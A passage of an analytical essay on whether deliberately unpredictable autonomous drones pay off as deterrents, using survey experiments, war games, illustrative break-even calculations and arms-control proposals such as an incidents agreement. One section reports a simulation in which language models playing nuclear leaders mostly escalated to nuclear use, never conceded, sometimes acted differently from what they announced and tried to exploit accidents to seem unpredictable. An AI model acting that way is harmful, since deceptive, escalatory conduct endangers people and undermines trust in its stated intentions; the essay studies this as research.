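The game shows that fast machines can cause unintended escalation, but one game can't show how often. It mainly tested how players use their own machines and how those machines behave, and did not measure whether fear of an opponent's machines makes people strike first. It also dates from 2020, when players had to imagine forces that militaries have only since begun to build on a large scale.

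### AI models as national leaders

Other researchers have let AI models make the decisions. As *AI Arms and Influence* recounts, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models were significantly more aggressive.

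Payne's simulation, published in February 2026, let crises develop over many turns. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

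Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning attack on the enemy's homeland, in 76 per cent. The models differed in how far they went:

| Share of each model's games | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
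| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high. Payne scored actions on a scale up to 1,000 and counted any score of 450 or more as tactical nuclear use. A threat of strategic attack scored 850, so a model that made this threat would count as having used nuclear weapons even if it had fired none. Still, the models were far more willing to use nuclear weapons than any government has been since 1945.

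The models also rarely backed down. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a small gesture to surrender, but none chose any of them in any game. If a rival's leaders relied heavily on advice from systems like these, deliberately creating a risk might produce counter-threats and no concessions. By contrast, some of the British MPs in the survey experiments did back down from an automated threat.

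Unpredictability did not bring success either. Gemini described it as an asset in 29 per cent of its turns, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It won 33 per cent of its games against the other models. Claude, which was reliable when stakes were low but often went further than it had announced when they were high, won 67 per cent. Each model played only 12 such games, so the gap may have other causes, but it does not support the idea that an erratic player gets its way.

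The evidence on preemption is thin and mixed. In one scenario built around fear of a first strike, Gemini deliberately launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. Playing against Gemini in the same scenario, Claude reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to attack, and chose to de-escalate. Preventive reasoning was more common. In every game about a rising power and a declining one, models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted. But their instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, which strongly encouraged that argument.

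Payne's program also occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and told only that model that the change was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. These accidents are a simple form of unordered escalation, although they could represent a disobedient officer or a garbled message as easily as an autonomous weapon.

Several models tried to exploit their own accidents. After one accident, GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent might now think it willing to "escalate unpredictably". Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure the territory it had gained. A leader who sees that an accident has frightened the other side can therefore turn it into a manufactured risk by not explaining it. Kennedy's patience in 1962 would have been harder to justify if Khrushchev had treated Anderson's death as a bargaining advantage.

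Accidents also caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war. Both involved GPT-5.2 in games with a deadline. In one, it chose a final nuclear warning. In the other, it chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into a full strategic attack. GPT-5.2 was much more cautious in games without a deadline, where its highest level of escalation was typically 175 on Payne's scale, compared with 900 in games with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

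These two cases fit Schelling's picture of a slope that gets steeper further down, because a small slip does the most harm to a player already near the bottom. They can't show how often real forces would have such accidents, since Payne set the accident rate and allowed accidents only to make things worse. Like the RAND game, the simulation tests how machines behave when they help make decisions in the fighting, but the models never had to decide whether to attack a rival's autonomous forces.

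## Whether the deterrent gain outweighs the added danger of war

A state that lets its drones stay a little unpredictable in a crisis accepts a higher chance of war in the hope of winning more disputes. Both increases may be small. But a war would do far more harm than winning most disputes would do good, so the state could win more often and still be worse off.

### A break-even test

A simple test compares the two effects. It is an illustration and not a published model, and most of its numbers are invented. Manufacturing a risk pays only if

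*g* × *V* > *d* × *L*

Here *g* is the added chance that the rival backs down, *V* is what the stake is worth to the threatener, *d* is the added chance of war, and *L* is the threatener's loss from a war. "Added" means compared with making the same demand with forces that fire only on orders.

Suppose a war would cost the threatener 100 and a disputed island is worth 5. If the drones make the rival 9 percentage points more likely to back down, the expected gain is 0.09 × 5, or 0.45. The added chance of war must then stay below 0.45 per cent, which is about one in 220. The limit rises with the stake and with the effect on the rival:

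| Added chance that the rival backs down | Limit if the stake is worth 5 | Limit if it is worth 20 | Limit if it is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 9 points | 0.45% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| 30 points | 1.5% | 6% | 15% |

If the chance of war in each crisis is exactly 0.45 per cent, the threatener breaks even. No single crisis would look reckless at that level, but over twenty of them the cumulative chance of war is about 8.6 per cent, and the threatener can expect a little under two extra concessions in return.

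The 9 points are the drop in British MPs' support for crossing Putin's line when a computer would carry out the threat, not the chance that a state will yield. If support among the people who decide falls from 70 to 61 per cent, crossing the line still has majority support and the government goes ahead, so the threatener gains nothing, but a fall from 54 to 45 per cent may be enough to stop it. The true value of *g* could therefore be close to zero or well above 0.09.

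In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the target's leaders could also weaken a nuclear threat by declaring publicly that they won't back down. That would lower *g*, and it could also raise *d* by making a later retreat embarrassing.

Schwartz and Horowitz add that the threatener may benefit early and suffer some of the harm later. In their first public survey, support for a significant increase in British defence spending was higher after an explicit nuclear threat than after a vague warning. Automating the threat made no measurable difference to this support, but they think the realistic alternative to an automated threat is often a vague one. If the rival's rearmament eventually reduces the threatener's gain by 0.2 per crisis, only 0.25 is left to set against the risk of war, and the limit on *d* drops to 0.25 per cent.

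### Where the added danger comes from

The added chance of war has three parts: unordered escalation by the threatener's own forces, an early strike by the rival, and an error by forces to which the rival has pre-delegated authority. For small risks, the parts simply add up. Some invented figures for one crisis:

| What happens | Added chance that it happens | Chance that it grows into war | Contribution to *d* |
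|---|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks without orders | 2% | 1 in 10 | 0.2% |
| The rival strikes the drones early | 1% | 1 in 5 | 0.2% |
| The rival's pre-delegated forces fire by mistake | 0.5% | 1 in 5 | 0.1% |
| Total | | | 0.5% |

The total is just over the limit of 0.45 per cent. A defence ministry that relied only on thorough tests of its own software would count just the first 0.2 per cent and approve the policy. The rest depends on what the rival does, which no software test can measure.

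Limited evidence suggests that people are tempted to disable an opponent's weapons when they have the chance. *Out of the Loop Again* describes war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues gave some groups of players a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. The chance to hack a nuclear command system is much more tempting than the chance to destroy a few parked drones, but even a hundredth of that rate would use up between a quarter and half of the 0.45 per cent.

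Estimates of *d* can also differ widely within the same government. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, recount that during the Cuban missile crisis Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior member of a working group, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Kennedy put it at one in five on the day the American blockade of Cuba began, and later reportedly put it between one in three and one in two.

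With a stake worth 5, a risk of one in 1,000 is worth running if it makes the rival just over 2 percentage points more likely to yield. At a risk of one in 100, the increase must be 20 points. At one in five, the stake would have to be worth more than 20 even if the threat were certain to work. These risk estimates cover the whole danger of the crisis, not only the part the blockade added, so they overstate the added risk, *d*. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates had been right, because the junior staff had not known how far the leaders were losing control.

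### Why the gamble might pay

A state that expects one serious crisis in a generation runs the added risk only once. If its reputation for dangerous drones discourages challenges, it may also face fewer crises. At the break-even level, five crises carry a cumulative risk of about 2.2 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for twenty.

The record of accidents at sea and in the air is also fairly reassuring. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that few major wars have begun with an accidental clash, though some crises came close. If fewer than one in ten drone incidents would lead to war, the figure in the first line of the table is too high. According to the report, though, the danger between the United States and China is probably greater than the record suggests, partly because both would gain so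 much from firing first.

Fear may make both sides more careful. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, takes seriously the possibility that the dangers of military AI will make decision-makers use it more cautiously. A rival worried about drones that might fire too readily might keep its ships at a distance, which would make a clash less likely and leave the side making the threat in control of the strait.

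A state may be able to get some of this caution without unpredictable machines. In a paper for CNAS (2021), Horowitz and Paul Scharre imagine a government announcing that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired on but will never fire first. If every state adopted the rule, nobody would have a reason to start shooting. They doubt that a rival would believe the much stronger claim that a machine will start a war over some act and no leader can stop it. So predictable drones might provide part of the gain at a much lower *d*.

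Survivable forces on both sides would help most. The rival would then have little reason to strike early or pre-delegate, so the last two dangers in the table would nearly vanish. The total would fall to about 0.2 per cent, low enough for the deterrent gain to outweigh the added danger of war.

### Why it probably doesn't

The rival can copy the policy by fielding equally unpredictable drones. If these frighten the first state just as much, each side will win about as many extra concessions as it makes over many crises. The gains then cancel out while the dangers from the two forces add up, so both states are worse off than if neither had fielded such drones. If each force adds 0.45 per cent to the chance of war in a crisis, the two together add 0.9 per cent in every crisis and about 16.5 per cent over twenty.

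The threatener also can't check whether it is within the limit. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the chance of war is below 0.45 per cent, it would need about 660 similar crises without a war. The rival's breaking point is just as hard to observe. Dixit and colleagues conclude that in 1962 each side at first greatly underestimated how tough the other was, and corrected its estimate almost too late.

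Dixit and colleagues' model of the Cuban missile crisis shows why such a mistake matters. Each side knows how bad a catastrophe would be for itself but not for its opponent. On each of thirteen days either side can concede. If neither does, disaster may strike, with a probability that starts at 1 per cent and rises daily. The players who fear disaster most give in first, so those still in the game are increasingly stubborn. In the last two days the chance of a concession falls sharply, just as the danger peaks. Two sides that held out until the final Saturday, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did, would have faced a cumulative risk of disaster close to 60 per cent. Dixit and colleagues stress that their inputs are informed guesses, but the results were similar when they varied how bad the catastrophe could be.

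The danger may also outlast the dispute. Dixit and colleagues argue that a threatener must be able to "go into reverse" very quickly once the rival complies, but it was doubtful whether this was possible even in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. US Air Force general Curtis LeMay still wanted to attack Cuba after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles. Fidel Castro had ordered Cuban gunners to fire on every American plane overhead, and he refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order.

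Drones out of radio contact pose a similar problem. CNAS compares them to the soldiers who fought the Battle of New Orleans because they had not heard that diplomats had signed a treaty ending the War of 1812. If a fleet adds 0.2 per cent to the chance of war in a one-month crisis, and its owner needs two more months to bring it fully under control, the total added chance is about 0.6 per cent. That is over the limit even if the rival never strikes early or pre-delegates.

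A working off switch doesn't fully solve this, because the rival must also believe that someone will use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One difficulty is that a government's intentions can change when new people take office or current officials change their minds. A promise to ground the drones next month has the same weakness, though the rival has to trust it for a much shorter time.

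Imitation seems the most serious of these objections, since it can cancel the deterrent gain even if the software works well. Accepting the added danger of war is easiest to defend when the stake is very large, the rival can't deploy similar forces and the owner can end the danger quickly. Few disputes between technologically equal powers meet all three conditions.

### Recall, abort and safer bases

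A recall function brings a drone home on command, and an abort function stops an attack that has already begun. Both reduce escalation that no one ordered, especially after the rival has conceded. But both need a radio link, and militaries want autonomy partly so that drones can keep operating without one. A time limit would partly address the loss of a link. For example, a drone might disarm itself after six hours unless it receives a new order.

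Verifying such functions is very hard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast verifying AI with verifying the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Nobody has an instrument that can distinguish banned software from permitted software in this way.

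Opening the code to inspectors would create another problem. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that the openness needed to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

A reliable recall function reduces the leverage, but not necessarily to zero. Suppose it halves the danger from unordered attacks, so that the total in the table falls from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. If the rival is as frightened as before, the gamble is now worth taking. If the rival relaxes and *g* drops from 9 points to 6, the limit falls to 0.3 per cent and the gamble is not worth taking. The recall function could also raise *g*, because a rival that trusts it knows it will be safe if it concedes.

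Survivable basing (dispersing, hiding or sheltering the drones) mainly reduces the risk of an early strike. According to the 2024 CNAS report, that risk is high in the Pacific because the side that makes the first effective attack usually wins in naval missile warfare, and China's missiles would do the most damage to aircraft still on the ground and ships still in port. If better bases cut the early-strike figure in the table from 0.2 to 0.05 per cent, the total falls to 0.35 per cent.

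A state can adopt survivable basing without a treaty. Its rival must be able to tell that a raid would fail. The rival can count shelters and airfields by satellite, but can't see what is inside them. Because the drones remain as dangerous as before, the state keeps its leverage. A state making the threat would therefore prefer this to a recall function, but survivable basing does not reduce the risk that a drone sinks a ship by mistake.

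### Keeping drones away from nuclear forces

States could keep autonomous forces out of the waters where missile submarines patrol, away from early-warning radars, and off the networks that carry nuclear orders. This would make all three dangers less likely to grow into a nuclear war. It would also lower *L*, because the wars that still happened would be more likely to stay conventional.

The two CNAS papers propose versions of this. The 2021 paper suggests making some areas, such as demilitarized zones, off limits to autonomous systems. The 2024 report recommends exclusion zones for armed uncrewed craft and an agreement not to put nuclear weapons on them. States will find it hardest to agree on zones where they need them most, because a government that withdraws its drones from disputed waters may seem to be giving up its claim to them.

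Radar and satellites can check whether a drone has entered a zone on the surface or in the air, but underwater drones are much harder to find. Observers also can't see whether a craft is being piloted remotely, so a zone is easier to police if it excludes all armed uncrewed craft, not only autonomous ones. A ban on nuclear weapons aboard these craft would need inspectors, and relations between the largest nuclear powers have become less favourable to inspection. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026.

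A state that accepts such zones gives up the most frightening part of its threat and keeps the local part. Drones near the island can still make the rival hesitate to land troops there. For a stake worth only 5, that may be all the leverage the state can sensibly use.

### Warning the rival and answering the telephone

Notification means telling a rival in advance where and when drones will patrol. A hotline lets the owner explain quickly when something goes wrong. Both make it less likely that a drone's mistake leads to war. A rival that expects an explanation can also keep its commanders under tighter instructions.

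*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline dozens of times after setting it up in 1963. The United States has had much less success communicating with China during crises. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's calls for several days. In 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, and then ignored them. In February 2023, within hours of a US fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023).

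Freeman and McFarland think Chinese leaders regard hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the United States to operate dangerously close to China. Chinese strategists also describe crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power. Pacific Forum (2022) reports that Beijing's idea of crisis management includes "manipulating risk calculations." This is some of the best real-world evidence that a government may let a danger persist because it is useful.

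China's failure to answer hotline calls isn't conclusive evidence, because it also has a more ordinary explanation. Chinese officials can't safely talk to a foreign government until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* finds that Beijing also sees advantages in hotlines, including safety and the chance to signal its intentions. China accepted American reassurance in 2020, when it feared an attack before the US election. Freeman and McFarland favour a text-based line that lets a junior officer confirm receipt without giving an answer.

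Engineers can test whether a hotline works, but nobody can verify in peacetime that the other side will answer it in a crisis. The rival also can't easily check a claim that a drone attack was an accident. A hotline removes leverage only if the state making the threat uses it to reassure the rival. That state could equally use it to say that it can't guarantee what its drones will do tomorrow.

### An Autonomous Incidents Agreement

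The most developed proposal is for an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the late 1960s their ships bumped into each other and their aircraft made threatening passes, and in 1968 the United States proposed talks. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to use recognized signals when manoeuvring nearby, and usually to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. They also agreed to report incidents through naval attachés and to hold a yearly review.

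The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Some still occurred, and Soviet warships deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s. Horowitz thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. That could be true even if collisions fell sharply, as long as few of them would have led to war.

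Horowitz and Scharre set out the idea of a similar agreement for autonomous systems in their 2021 CNAS paper, and Horowitz returned to it in 2026. States would agree on how their drones behave near other countries' forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult when something goes wrong, perhaps over a dedicated hotline. The agreement would prevent some dangerous encounters and so reduce escalation that no one ordered. It would also make early strikes and mistaken replies less likely, because the rival would know how the drones normally behave.

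The 1972 agreement leaves a gap for uncrewed aircraft that a new agreement could fill. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it, and the drone was lost. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), the fighter's actions would have broken the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had had a crew. According to the 2024 CNAS report, better rules probably would not have prevented the collision, because a state that wants to harass a drone can break them.

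An agreement on behaviour is easier to verify than one on software. If the rule is that a drone must keep 500 metres from crewed ships, anyone with a radar can check whether it does, but observers can't see how autonomous it is. Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights or radio signals to show this, but a state might lie, and even an honest marking might confuse the other side. A drone's good behaviour in peacetime is also weak evidence of what it will do once its owner loads the wartime software.

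Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, and earlier rules show how it could break down. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships, so their navies abandoned the rules. The United States and China reached a maritime agreement in 1998 that borrowed much from the 1972 text but, as the U.S. Naval Institute points out, left out its system of signals. Dangerous encounters between the two countries have continued.

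Both sides have shown some interest. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, wrote in favour of such measures for military AI in 2020, citing the 1972 agreement. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is right because the technology is now useful in war but its future military forms can still be influenced.

This agreement would take away more leverage than any of the other measures, because a manufactured risk works only if the rival can't be sure what the drones will do. In the running example, suppose the agreement halves the danger from unordered attacks and from the rival's mistakes, bringing the total to 0.35 per cent, but also cuts *g* from 9 points to 3. The total is then above the limit of 0.15 per cent, and the threatener would do better to make its demand with forces that fire only on orders. A government that fields drones for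 ordinary military reasons loses little by signing, but one that wants its rival to fear them has a reason to refuse, or to sign and break the rules in a crisis, when a violation would be especially alarming.
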